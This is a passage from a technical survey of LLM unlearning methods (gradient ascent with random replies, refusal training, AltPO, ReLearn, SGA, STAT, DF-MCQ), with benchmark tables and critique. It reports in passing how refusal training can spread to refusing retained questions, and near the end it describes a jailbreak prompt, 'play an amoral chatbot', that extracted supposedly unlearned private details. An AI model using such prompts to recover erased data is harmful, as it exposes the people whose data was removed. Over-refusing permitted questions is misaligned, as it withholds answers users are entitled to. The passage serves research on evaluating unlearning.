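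*Who's Harry Potter* leaves open whether its method would work on non-fiction. Textbooks have fewer unique terms, and the content to be removed may be an idea or cultural perspective that can be phrased in many ways. Replacing "Quidditch" with "Skyball" doesn't make a sentence false or strange, but it is much harder to find a harmless replacement for a step in a laboratory method, where the knowledge lies in how ordinary terms are combined.

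## Random replies and "I don't know" as substitute answers

Eldan and Russinovich needed a second model, a dictionary and several corrections to estimate what a model not trained on the novels would have written. Substitute answers that ignore the question are much simpler to produce. A developer can use a reply to a different question, a string of random tokens, or "I don't know" without understanding the material.

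### A loss in three parts

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, added random replies to gradient ascent instead of replacing it. Their aim was modest. They imagined a developer who has examples of bad output but cannot pay people to write good ones, and who would accept nonsense as long as the bad output stops. Each training step combines three gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

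$L_{\text{fgt}}$ is the gradient-ascent loss on the undesirable answer. $L_{\text{rdn}}$ is the ordinary loss on replies unrelated to the prompt, which a developer can take from a set of harmless questions and answers. $L_{\text{nor}}$ is the same kind of KL penalty as in the TOFU baseline, computed on normal text. The three ε values are the weights on these losses.

The normal data had to have the same format as the forget set. Otherwise the model could learn a shortcut, such as writing nonsense whenever the prompt looked like a question.

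Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the random replies. A model can stop giving an answer because it has lost that answer or because it can no longer write sentences, and practice on fluent, irrelevant replies should make the second outcome less likely. The other reason concerns the size of the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the undesirable answer and $g_{\text{rdn}}$ the gradient of the loss on a random reply. A small step of size λ that uses both raises the loss on the undesirable answer by about

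$$\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g\cdot g_{\text{rdn}}$$

Ascent alone contributes $\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2$. When the model is confident in its answer, g is small and its square is tiny. The other term shrinks only in proportion to g, and it helps whenever the two gradients oppose each other. In the three-word example, with "Ron" at 0.90, ascent contributes 0.017λ and a step towards "her" adds 0.103λ, about six times as much. In a real model, a random reply might not oppose the undesirable answer, and Yao and colleagues say only that they hope some will.

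Their trials of gradient ascent alone show that a high loss on the harmful answers doesn't reliably mean unlearning has worked. In OPT-1.3B, a small open model, this loss had climbed to about 60 after 200 batches, yet the model still answered harmful prompts with insults. It replied with blank space only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. Ascent had probably made the recorded answers unlikely while leaving many other offensive answers available, much as "Hermione" took the place of "Ron".

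### With and without the random replies

Yao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using two OPT models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first task was to stop harmful replies. A moderation model flagged about half of the replies to harmful prompts before unlearning and between 1% and 7% afterwards, even on prompts left out of training. The second was to stop the models from reciting the first Harry Potter novel, which the researchers had trained them on beforehand. The third was to stop wrong answers to misleading questions.

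The researchers credit the random replies with preserving the quality of ordinary answers. In the harmfulness runs, a reward model (a model that scores the quality of replies) did rate ordinary answers higher when training included them. But most of these runs also differed in other settings. For OPT-1.3B, the learning rate was ten times lower with random replies than without. For Llama 2, the weight on the ascent term was 40 times higher. Of the nine pairs of runs, only two differ in the random replies alone. Both use Llama 2 with LoRA, and both keep the KL penalty:

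| Llama 2 | Bad output on trained prompts | Reward on ordinary prompts | Similarity to original model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, before unlearning | 81% | −4.657 | −0.268 |
| Novel, ascent | 0% | −4.664 | −0.435 |
| Novel, ascent and random replies | 1% | −4.827 | −0.366 |
| Wrong answers, before unlearning | 49.5% | −3.467 | −0.430 |
| Wrong answers, ascent | 13% | −2.579 | −0.505 |
| Wrong answers, ascent and random replies | 11.5% | −2.100 | −0.620 |

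Higher is better in the last two columns. The random replies made almost no difference to forgetting, and on the novel the difference was one prompt in a hundred. On ordinary prompts, they lowered the reward and raised the similarity in one task and did the opposite in the other. The reward may also be too noisy to support firm conclusions, since Yao and colleagues attribute one rise above the original model's score to random sampling.

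Both versions responded to attempts to extract the novel by outputting a single repeated character, even though one had been trained on fluent text. The ascent term seems to have outweighed the training on substitute answers, so these experiments provide little evidence about what relabelling can do by itself.

The task with misleading questions also shows that a model may need to forget very little. The model gave fewer wrong answers even to questions that were not in the training, and it can hardly have forgotten those particular errors. Yao and colleagues explain that it only has to learn which kind of question to leave unanswered. This is useful, but it is closer to suppressing wrong answers than to removing them.

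### Two per cent of the cost

Yao and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to make a model's replies safer. RLHF trains the model on good replies, trains a reward model on people's preferences, and then uses the reward model to adjust the language model. With OPT-1.3B on a single A100 processor, unlearning took about 2% as long as the full RLHF procedure.

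The abstract claims better alignment performance in this fraction of the time, but that holds only for ascent without random replies. On the trained prompts, 1% of its replies were harmful, compared with 4% for RLHF and 6% for ascent with random replies. With 200 test prompts, that is two, eight and twelve replies respectively. On new prompts, the rates were 3%, 7.5% and 7%, in the same order. Ascent does save time, but the model with the lowest rate mostly returned whitespace or gibberish, while RLHF, which also teaches a model what to write, produced varied text.

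Yao and colleagues also replaced the random replies with the sentence "I can't assist it." and tuned the weights again. The harmful rate was 1% on trained prompts and 3% on new ones, the same as for ascent without a substitute, and the text was readable. They add that a developer could get a similar result without changing the training, by detecting nonsensical outputs and replacing them with a standard sentence. The refusal would then only make the output more presentable, and the forgetting would come from ascent.

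### Smoothed gradient ascent

Two years later, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, again combined ascent with harmless data. Ordinary label smoothing keeps a classifier from becoming overconfident by moving a little of the target from the correct class to the others. Smoothed Gradient Ascent (SGA) applies this idea to whole examples. It groups each forget example with K − 1 normal ones and gives them these weights:

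$$\text{forget: } -\left(1-\tfrac{K-1}{K}r\right) \qquad \text{each normal example: } -\tfrac{r}{K}$$

A negative weight means ascent, a positive one means descent, and r is the smoothing rate. At r = 0 the method is plain ascent. With four normal examples and r = −0.5, the forget example gets a weight of −1.4 and each normal example gets +0.1. With r = 0.5, the weights are −0.6 and −0.1, so training would raise the loss on the normal examples too. (Pang and colleagues reverse the sign of r when they derive a formula for its best value, so their formulas do not all agree.)

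On TOFU, the normal examples are the retained questions and answers closest in meaning to the forget example. If none is close enough, a safe reply such as "I don't know" replaces them. For the other benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini wrote the normal examples. In Pang and colleagues' loss, each normal example has its own prompt, so SGA is closer to GradDiff with carefully chosen neighbours than to relabelling.

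The benefit varied greatly with the model. On TOFU's 1% forget set, SGA raised forget quality for OPT-2.7B from 0.054 under ascent to 0.405 but slightly reduced utility. For Llama-2-7B, no smoothing rate improved on ascent's 0.0068 until the researchers used normal examples written by GPT-4o-mini, which raised the score to 0.266. The same change lowered the best score for Phi-1.5 from 0.097 to 0.0068. The best smoothing rate depends on the model, the forget set and the normal data, and it shifts during training. Developers therefore have to try several values.

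SGA did not reliably prevent collapse either. One test used the first Harry Potter novel and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Under ascent, OPT-2.7B's perplexity rose from about 16 to roughly 10⁷¹. Pang and colleagues report a lowest value of about 670,000 for SGA, compared with 15.8 for the three-part loss of Yao and colleagues. SGA's weights help explain this, because they always add up to −1 and a more negative r also strengthens the ascent. On MUSE's news articles, the retain-set knowledge score fell from 55.2 to 1.9, which Pang and colleagues count as a pass because it is above zero.

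### Random tokens

Chen, Luo and Tang (2025), in *YNU at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, removed ascent altogether. Their method, Synthetic Token Alternative Training (STAT), replaces each answer in the forget set with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. It then trains on this noise by ordinary descent, alternating with real examples from the retain set:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\; s\sim Q}\,\ell(s\mid x;\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\,\ell(y\mid x;\theta)$$

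Here s is the random text and Q is the uniform distribution it comes from. The idea comes from image classification, where a model that wasn't trained on an example might be expected to guess its label at random. The analogy is weak for language, since a model with no training data about a person still answers in sentences. But unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum. When the random text is freshly sampled each time, the model minimizes the loss by giving every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss is then about 10.8 per token, and the average gradient shrinks as the model approaches that point.

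Chen and colleagues built STAT for a 2025 unlearning competition that averages three scores, with higher counting as better on each. On the competition's 7-billion-parameter model, STAT scored 0.834 on the main task measure, which relies on word overlap, while ascent and GradDiff both scored zero. It also kept a score of 0.436 on MMLU, against 0.269 for ascent, which is close to guessing. But STAT scored only 0.139 on membership inference, against 0.912 for ascent. STAT therefore seems to have stopped the model from giving the answers while leaving signs that it had trained on them.

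In another test, on a 1-billion-parameter model, STAT scored 0.952 on the main measure and GradDiff scored 0.612. This result supports descent on substitute answers over ascent, but Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate in every unlearning run and report that ascent is very sensitive to it. GradDiff might have scored closer to STAT if its learning rate had been tuned separately.

They also asked another language model to write fluent substitute answers, and the score dropped to 0.632. They attribute the drop to fluent answers sharing more words with the originals, which a measure based on word overlap counts as less forgetting. Noise therefore has an advantage on this measure that does not reflect how much knowledge remains.

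### TOFU's refusal baseline

A refusal is also independent of the question, but unlike noise it is something that a developer might want users to read. Maini and colleagues included refusals among the original methods on TOFU. They paired each forget-set question with one of about 100 sentences such as "I'm not sure" and "I haven't learned about that topic", and minimized

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R, w) + L(S_F^{\text{idk}}, w)$$

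where $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ is the forget set with refusals as answers. They call the method preference optimization, after direct preference optimization (DPO), the kind of training from which NPO also derives. But they found the original DPO loss unstable here, and what they used is plain relabelling with a retain set.

Training on refusals failed in the same ways as the other baselines. Much as with GradDiff, utility on Llama-2-7B first fell sharply while forget quality improved, then recovered while forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues suspect that the forget and retain losses conflicted.

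Later results at 1% are more favourable to refusals on utility. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists a utility change of −0.0021 for refusals, −0.0233 for ascent and −0.0198 for GradDiff. Only refusals pass on forget quality, scoring 0.0971 compared with 0.0068 for ascent and 0.0143 for GradDiff. It is unclear which model these figures describe, because the paper uses both Phi-1.5 and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, does not name the model beside the scores, and reuses results from earlier work.

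The difference in forget quality is also smaller than it looks. The 1% forget set has only 40 questions, so the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is always a whole number of fortieths. A p-value of 0.0971 corresponds to a gap of 11 fortieths, and 0.0068 to a gap of 15. The model before unlearning had a gap of 16. The pass mark lies between 12 and 13 fortieths.

Pang and colleagues do name their models, and their scores for the same forget set show how much depends on the choice:

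| Model and method | Forget quality | Utility | Word overlap, forget set | Word overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before unlearning | 0.000004 | 0.624 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrained | 1 | 0.627 | 0.408 | 0.983 |
| Llama-2-7B, ascent | 0.0068 | 0.599 | 0.482 | 0.920 |
| Llama-2-7B, GradDiff | 0.0068 | 0.600 | 0.487 | 0.918 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 0.0030 | 0.632 | 0.175 | 0.917 |
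| OPT-2.7B, before unlearning | 0.0013 | 0.511 | 0.754 | 0.881 |
| OPT-2.7B, retrained | 1 | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.767 |
| OPT-2.7B, ascent | 0.054 | 0.485 | 0.449 | 0.644 |
| OPT-2.7B, GradDiff | 0.097 | 0.483 | 0.409 | 0.602 |
| OPT-2.7B, refusals | 0.097 | 0.371 | 0.039 | 0.359 |

On Llama-2-7B, training on refusals preserved the most utility but had the lowest forget quality of the three methods. On OPT-2.7B, it matched GradDiff on forget quality but damaged utility much more. On Phi-1.5, it scored nearly the same as gradient ascent throughout, and the model's answers still shared half their words with the originals, so the model had probably not learned to refuse very often.

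### Refusing and guessing

A model can refuse every question about a forgotten author and still fail the forgetting test, because forget quality depends on the truth ratio and not on the text the model generates. Suppose that, after adjusting for length, a model gives the paraphrased true answer a probability of 0.40 and the false ones 0.10 on average. The truth ratio is the second number divided by the first, or 0.25. A retrained model might give 0.20 and 0.16, a ratio of 0.80. If refusal training makes every specific answer ten times less likely, the first model's probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.01. It now outputs "I don't know", but its ratio is still 0.25 because the true answer remains four times as likely as the average false one.

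The low score is deserved in this example, because anyone who can read the model's probabilities can still recover the knowledge. Maini and colleagues anticipated this problem when they asked how to tell whether a model that abstains has lost the information.

The test can also fail a model that has never seen any of the invented authors. Maini and colleagues compared the base Llama-2-7B with the retrained models. It passed with the 1% forget set (p = 0.165) but failed with the 5% set (p = 0.030) and the 10% set (p = 0.003). Unlike the base model, the retrained models had learned from the remaining authors what TOFU's answers look like. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles one that has not seen the forgotten authors but has learned to answer every question about an author, and so guesses. These guesses share phrasing with the real answers, which is why the retrained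 Llama-2-7B has a higher word overlap on the forget set than the refusing model.

Whether this counts against refusals depends on what the unlearned model should imitate. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that it should behave as the base model does with unfamiliar material. For a chat model, this means admitting ignorance in a way that fits the question, which they prefer to random tokens or a misleading guess. Yao and colleagues had similarly thought that giving no answer was better than giving a wrong one, as the model in *Who's Harry Potter* did when it called Harry an actor.

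This is a reasonable position for a company that answers to its users, and a made-up fact about a real person could also do harm. But it only justifies how the model should behave. Someone who asks a company to erase personal data also needs to know whether the data can still be recovered, and a refusal is not evidence either way. A model that refuses questions about one obscure person but guesses about others may even reveal that someone asked for the removal.

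### Refusals that spread

When a loss pairs hundreds of similar questions with the same few refusals, the model can easily lower it by refusing every question of that kind. The model has to learn the exceptions from the retain set. Maini and colleagues note that unlearning requires a kind of overfitting, because the model must change its answers about one author without changing its answers about any other, whereas training methods tend to generalize.

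The OPT-2.7B results fit this account. Word overlap on the retained authors fell from 0.881 to 0.359 with refusals, much further than with ascent or GradDiff. Li and colleagues report a more extreme case with PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts. They used DPO with "I don't know" answers to make the chat model Mistral-7B forget 20 of the questions. Its overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.0 to 0.00 on the forgotten questions and to 0.06 on the retained ones. With the same method, Llama-2-7B still had an overlap of 0.86 on the retained questions.

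These scores count shared words, so they cannot distinguish a model that refuses everything from a broken one. Li and colleagues name only GradDiff and the KL variant as methods that need a retain set, so their DPO runs probably had no retained examples to limit the spread. On Llama-2-7B with TOFU, where refusal training did include retained examples, overlap on the retained authors stayed at 0.917, almost the same as under ascent. Training on refusals can therefore cause them to spread, but does not always do so.

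### Refusals written for the question

Li and colleagues found another weakness in stock refusals. Models trained on them gave less trustworthy answers, which could be misleading or fail to mention the person in question, and the unlearning carried over poorly to rephrased questions. They instead have the model write its own refusals before unlearning. Given instructions and a few examples, it answers each forget-set question by naming the subject and saying that it has no information. They report that these tailored refusals can improve both the answers and their robustness to rephrasing. *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning* (ICLR 2026) also moves away from stock refusals with its method, TRU, which uses refusals that come with reasoning.

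The larger question for Li and colleagues was whether unlearning needs methods of its own. Knowledge editing changes a stored fact, for example by replacing the name of a former president with that of the current one. If the new "fact" is a refusal, the same tools can serve for unlearning. They tested five of them, including AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights in directions chosen to leave other knowledge alone, and WISE, which writes its edits to a separate side memory. The table gives word overlap with the correct answers, first on the forgotten questions and then on the retained ones:

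| Method | Llama-2-7B, general facts | Mistral-7B, general facts | Llama-2-7B, contracts | Mistral-7B, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |

Editing worked best on the general facts, which the models had learned in their original training. On Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit removed more of the targeted facts than GradDiff and preserved more of the rest. On the contracts, which the models had learned by fine-tuning, AlphaEdit destroyed most of the answers it should have kept, and WISE removed almost nothing on Llama-2-7B. Editing is therefore a strong baseline for some uses. Results on TOFU, where models learn about the authors by fine-tuning, may not predict well how a method handles knowledge from original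 training.

Refusals are practical for editing because many questions can share one answer. The older editing methods ROME and MEMIT break down when they make many edits in a row. Li and colleagues joined several forget-set questions into one, gave it a single refusal as the answer, and report that both methods then outperformed all the unlearning baselines.

Li and colleagues treat a refusal as the model's version of an empty answer, and their definition of unlearning requires only that the output differ from the original answer. By that definition, a model that still stores a fact but declines to state it counts as having unlearned the fact. WISE illustrates the problem because its edits go in a side memory and need not erase anything from the weights that held the fact.

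## Plausible wrong answers as substitutes: AltPO and ReLearn

One TOFU question asks what the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, do for a living. The model has learned that her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. To reply "I don't know", it has to change its prediction starting with the first word, whereas to reply that the father is a florist and the mother a chef, it only has to change the occupations in its original answer.

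This affects the size of the update. As in the three-word example, descent barely pushes on words to which the model already gives a high probability, so most of the push comes from "florist" and "chef". Every refusal in the forget set, however, begins with a word to which the model gave a very low probability. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed refusals therefore require more drastic changes to the weights, which can degrade the model's answers. Its method, AltPO, instead uses wrong answers written for each question.

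### Five alternatives to one answer

In AltPO, the model writes its own substitute answers before unlearning starts. It receives a forget-set question, the original answer, and an instruction to write another version with "alternate plausible facts that change answer details". Mekala and colleagues sample five alternatives for each question. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the pairs of occupations in the five alternatives were florist and chef, dentist and financial advisor, audiologist and veterinarian, and, twice, chef and scientist.

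A model trained on one alternative can memorize it and give the false answer as confidently as it used to give the correct one. Five conflicting alternatives cannot all be likely, so the model has to spread its probability over them. But sampling doesn't guarantee much variety. For a question about how another author's parents influenced his work, two of the five alternatives made the father a painter and the mother an author, and a third mentioned the same two professions without saying which parent had which.

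The loss compares an alternative $y_a$ with the original answer y:

$$L_{\text{AltPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_a}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]+w_r\,\ell(y_r\mid x_r;\theta)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $w_r$ is the weight on ordinary training with retained examples. The part in square brackets is the DPO loss, which NPO shortens by leaving out the better answer. Its gradient raises the alternative and lowers the original, both multiplied by

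$$W = \frac{2}{1+R^{\beta}}$$

where R measures how far the alternative has gained on the original since training began. At the start R is 1 and so is W, which means that AltPO begins with full-strength descent on the alternative and full-strength ascent on the original. Suppose the florist answer has become 10,000 times more likely and the engineer answer a million times less likely. R is then 10¹⁰, and with β at 0.1 the weight has dropped to 0.18.

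The subtraction inside the loss also helps preserve the probability of ordinary words. Both answers begin with "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are", so those words contribute equally to each half and cancel exactly. The answers then differ by a word, "distinguished" in the original and "unique" in the alternative, but both continue with "with her father working as a", which nearly cancels. The remaining loss mainly shifts probability from "civil engineer" to "florist". If the preferred answer is a refusal, nothing cancels, and the loss lowers the probability of the original answer's harmless words along with that of the fact. Eldan and Russinovich had raised the same objection to gradient ascent, using "my name is" as an example.

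After training, the model's output described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father as a well-known actor and her mother as a military officer. Neither occupation appears among the five alternatives, so, in this case at least, the model had learned to generate its own answer rather than repeat one of them.

### AltPO's results on TOFU

Neither forget quality nor model utility reflects what a model writes about the forgotten authors, so Mekala and colleagues added two measures. For forget utility, GPT-4o mini checks whether each answer to a forget-set question is coherent and consistent with the question. It accepts a falsehood or a refusal but not an answer that changes the author's name. For the cleanness test, a classifier estimates the probability that each answer is not gibberish. The statistical test used for forget quality then compares these estimates with those for the retrained model's answers.

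The refusal variant in this comparison uses the same DPO loss as AltPO with "I don't know" answers in place of the alternatives, so the two differ mainly in the substitute answer. Mekala and colleagues tuned each method separately and averaged three runs on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They describe AltPO as changing the model's weights directly and contrast it with methods that add modules, which points to full fine-tuning. For the 10% forget set, they report:

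| Method | Forget quality | Cleanness test | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0002 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00004 | near 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.68 | near 0 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Refusal variant | 0.37 | near 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO and NPO are practically tied on forget quality, since the scores vary between runs by about as much as the two methods differ. They are also tied at 5%, where they score 0.26 and 0.24. AltPO's main advantage is that its text is more coherent. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the NPO model produced a string of word fragments, and even the refusal variant answered a similar question with "hh alloof. hopefully." The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the paper gives NPO's forget utility as 0.20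 in its main comparison and 0.52 in a later one. AltPO lost most of its points by slightly altering names.

The cleanness test is so strict that even the model before unlearning fails it, although all of its answers make sense. With hundreds of questions, a small difference in the classifier's estimates is enough to fail. AltPO's pass did not carry over to Llama-3.2-3B, where its score on the test was 0.00003, though its forget utility was again 0.86 and its forget quality was 0.51.

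Forget quality depended heavily on the number of alternatives per question. It was 0.06 with one, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The average probability that the model assigned to its own answers fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model. More alternatives therefore lower the model's confidence in its false answers, but they also make it less like the retrained model, which never saw the authors and still answers with high confidence. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they averaged over 20 replacement names.

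If the model writes its own alternative answers, it may leak parts of the original answers, because it was trained on them. Mekala and colleagues tried generating the alternatives with the base Llama-2-7B instead, which had not been trained on TOFU. Forget quality was 0.71 and forget utility 0.94, so a developer who doubts the model's ability to follow the instruction can have a different model write the alternatives.

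### ReLearn's account of what ascent breaks

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, also want readable answers, as AltPO does, but they reject its push against the original answer. They compare ascent and NPO to a seesaw. When the target word's probability falls, the model's second choice becomes more likely, as "Hermione" did in place of "Ron", and it may be just as sensitive as the original. Further training then lowers that word's probability too, until the probability shifts to words unrelated to the question. If the model had only one strong candidate at the start, the probability shifts directly to unrelated words.

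Xu and colleagues support this with the five most likely next words under each method, which do show the shift. The account is less successful at predicting where the probability ends up, which can be on one useless word instead of scattered across many. When asked how fans could contact an invented writer called Priya Gupta, both the ascent and the NPO model repeated the word "at" 128 times. The perplexity of this text was about 1.2, so the model was almost certain of each "at".

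A related pattern appeared in the models' layers. When the original model completed a sentence about a man's mailing address, its middle layers produced "address" and "location", then parts of the actual address. The NPO model also reached "address", but after the twentieth layer it produced only "at". The ReLearn model kept the general concepts but did not produce the actual address. These are selected examples, so they illustrate the explanation but do not establish how often it holds.

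### Vague answers instead of false ones

ReLearn's substitute answers are deliberately vague, whereas AltPO's are specific and false. For each question in the forget set, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes four variants. One rephrases it, one adds context, one contains typing errors, and one approaches the fact from a different angle. For a question about Isabella Marquez's email address, the variants include a misspelled version and one about her account at an invented company. DeepSeek-V3 then writes an answer to each variant, such as that she can be reached through "an electronic messaging system".

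A further check looks for private details in the new answers and sends any failures back for rewriting. To stop the model from tying the new behaviour to the question-and-answer format, Xu and colleagues also split the answers into sentence beginnings and endings for it to complete. They mix the result with an equal amount of general questions and conversation. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ReLearn}} = L_{\text{forget+general}} + L_{\text{retain}} + L_{\text{KL}}$$

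The first term is an ordinary loss on the new answers and general data, and the second is an ordinary loss on the retain set. The last is a KL penalty on the retain set. The original answer does not appear in the loss.

All the experiments used LoRA adapters of rank 8, including those with ascent and NPO. ReLearn is therefore an early combination of relabelling and adapters, but the paper has no full fine-tuning runs to show what the adapters contributed. Writing the data for a benchmark cost about $0.42, and data writing and training together took four hours on the smaller of the two benchmarks.

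### Measuring a vague answer

Xu and colleagues devised three measures of their own. The Knowledge Forgetting Rate counts an answer as forgotten if it contains fewer than 30% of the original's key names and terms, or if a classifier finds that it contradicts the original. The Knowledge Retention Rate requires more than 30% of the key terms and no contradiction. The Linguistic Score combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary from linguistics, Brunet's index (BI) and Honoré's statistic (HS). Without its logarithms, it is the harmonic mean of

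$$\frac{1}{1+\text{PPL}},\qquad \frac{1}{1+\text{BI}},\qquad \frac{\text{HS}}{1+\text{HS}}$$

where PPL is perplexity. Honoré's statistic is usually in the hundreds or thousands, which makes the last number almost exactly 1, so the score depends on the other two. Brunet's index does the useful work with repetitive text. For a row of "at", it is 128, compared with about 8 for a normal answer. Perplexity alone would rate the repeated word as excellent.

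The results below are for the chat version of Llama-2-7B. KnowUnDo is a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote about the private details of invented people. GPT-4o rates Relevance from 1 to 5, and both Relevance and the Linguistic Score are measured on answers to the forget set.

| Benchmark and method | Forgetting rate | Retention rate | Linguistic Score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowUnDo, before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 4.74 |
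| KnowUnDo, GradDiff | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| KnowUnDo, NPO with retain loss | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 1.09 |
| KnowUnDo, ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 4.10 |
| TOFU 10%, before unlearning | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 4.32 |
| TOFU 10%, GradDiff | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| TOFU 10%, NPO with retain loss | 1.00 | 0.54 | near 0 | 1.04 |
| TOFU 10%, ReLearn | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 3.55 |

ReLearn forgot somewhat less but preserved far more. Three volunteers who rated anonymized answers found the same pattern. They gave ReLearn 4.30 out of 5 for forgetting and 4.72 for relevance, and gave NPO 4.82 and 1.22. MMLU scores hardly differed between the methods, so the models that wrote "at at at" had not lost their general knowledge.

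However, the comparison favours ReLearn in several ways. It used general data and several variants of each question, which the baselines did not, and it had two retain losses to their one. On TOFU, the learning rate chosen for GradDiff was 10 times ReLearn's, and the rate for NPO was 30 times ReLearn's. Xu and colleagues tuned the baselines' rates but tried no values between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the values that Mekala and colleagues searched for NPO lie at the bottom of that gap or inside it. None of the baselines trains on substitute answers, so the results cannot show whether vague answers work better than refusals or falsehoods.

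Vague answers can also raise the forgetting rate. The original model described the author Elvin Mammadov as depicting Azerbaijani culture and LGBTQ+ experiences. After ReLearn, its answer was that the individual in question had enriched fiction with "a unique blend of cultural perspectives". Such an answer can count as forgotten because it lacks the key terms, even though it is a vaguer version of the truth. This follows naturally from how ReLearn makes its data, since DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the original answer to be less specific.

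ReLearn held up better than gradient ascent and NPO when the number format or the prompt changed. When Xu and colleagues converted the weights from one 16-bit format to a slightly coarser one, the forgetting rate dropped by 9.7% for ascent and 18.2% for NPO, but rose by 1.4% for ReLearn. The NPO model, which had produced a garbled address for one man, now gave the correct street and city. Under a jailbreak prompt that told the model to play an amoral chatbot, the ascent and NPO models again leaked some details, including Priya Gupta's full email address, while the ReLearn model's output mentioned only that she had an official email channel. These tests show that a model reduced to gibberish can still retain the original answer in a form that is easy to recover.

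### Is the push necessary?

Mekala and colleagues think the push against the original answers is necessary. When they removed it and trained only on the alternatives and the retain set, forget quality at 10% fell from 0.74 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹² with a DPO-style loss and to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the ordinary loss. By the usual approximation for this test, training on alternatives alone closed between an eighth and a quarter of the gap to the retrained model, while a pass requires about 70%. The answers remained sensible, with forget utilities of 0.95 and 0.87.

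How the loss suppresses the original answer also matters. Combining gradient descent on the alternatives with gradient ascent on the original raised forget quality to 0.14, which passes, but lowered forget utility to 0.49. The DPO loss avoided most of this damage because its weight shrinks as the alternative becomes more likely relative to the original.

ReLearn does not push down the true answer, yet it reports forgetting rates above 80%. The two findings are compatible because ReLearn's metric scores the words the model writes, while forget quality measures whether the model still prefers the true answer to false ones. Xu and colleagues did not report forget quality, so their results don't show whether ReLearn would pass. Training only on vague text gives little reason to expect that it would. A vague answer raises neither "florist" nor "dentist" relative to "civil engineer", so the old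 ranking of specific answers may survive.

The ReLearn paper does have some evidence against reversing the loss. When ReLearn was applied to a model that had already gone through NPO, retention and fluency recovered considerably, but retention stayed below that of a model trained with ReLearn alone. The paper concludes that reversing the loss does damage that later training only partly repairs. However, this evidence applies to NPO without a substitute answer, and AltPO's results suggest that a matching alternative prevents much of the harm.

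### Hiding a fact among others

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, object to substitute answers altogether. In their view, a model has unlearned a fact if it is as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without that fact. Adding false answers moves some probability to a few distractors but leaves the original connection between question and answer in place, and a question that rules out the distractors may bring the true answer back. They call this obfuscation and count ReLearn as an example, though they tested neither ReLearn nor AltPO.

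Their test case was Liu and colleagues' improved version of *Who's Harry Potter*, applied to real people with Wikipedia pages. The model gave wrong answers to open questions, but on multiple-choice questions with five options it still chose the right answer 36.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% before unlearning and 20% for guessing. For one pair of people, its accuracy was 71.8%, higher than before unlearning.

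Sun and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a man was born in a certain town. The model answered yes every time, whether the statement was true or false. That is a serious defect, but the answers don't distinguish true statements from false ones, so the multiple-choice results are much better evidence of remaining knowledge.

Their alternative, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about a person, while keeping its original predictions for other people. The model then refused 92.7% of open questions without any training on refusals, and its accuracy fell to 18.9% on multiple-choice questions, the format it was trained on. When told to answer yes or no, however, it answered yes to 78% of the true statements, of which there were only 23, and to 58% to 66% of the false ones, so a little knowledge may have remained.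 Sun and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused only at a higher rank.

### Teaching a model falsehoods

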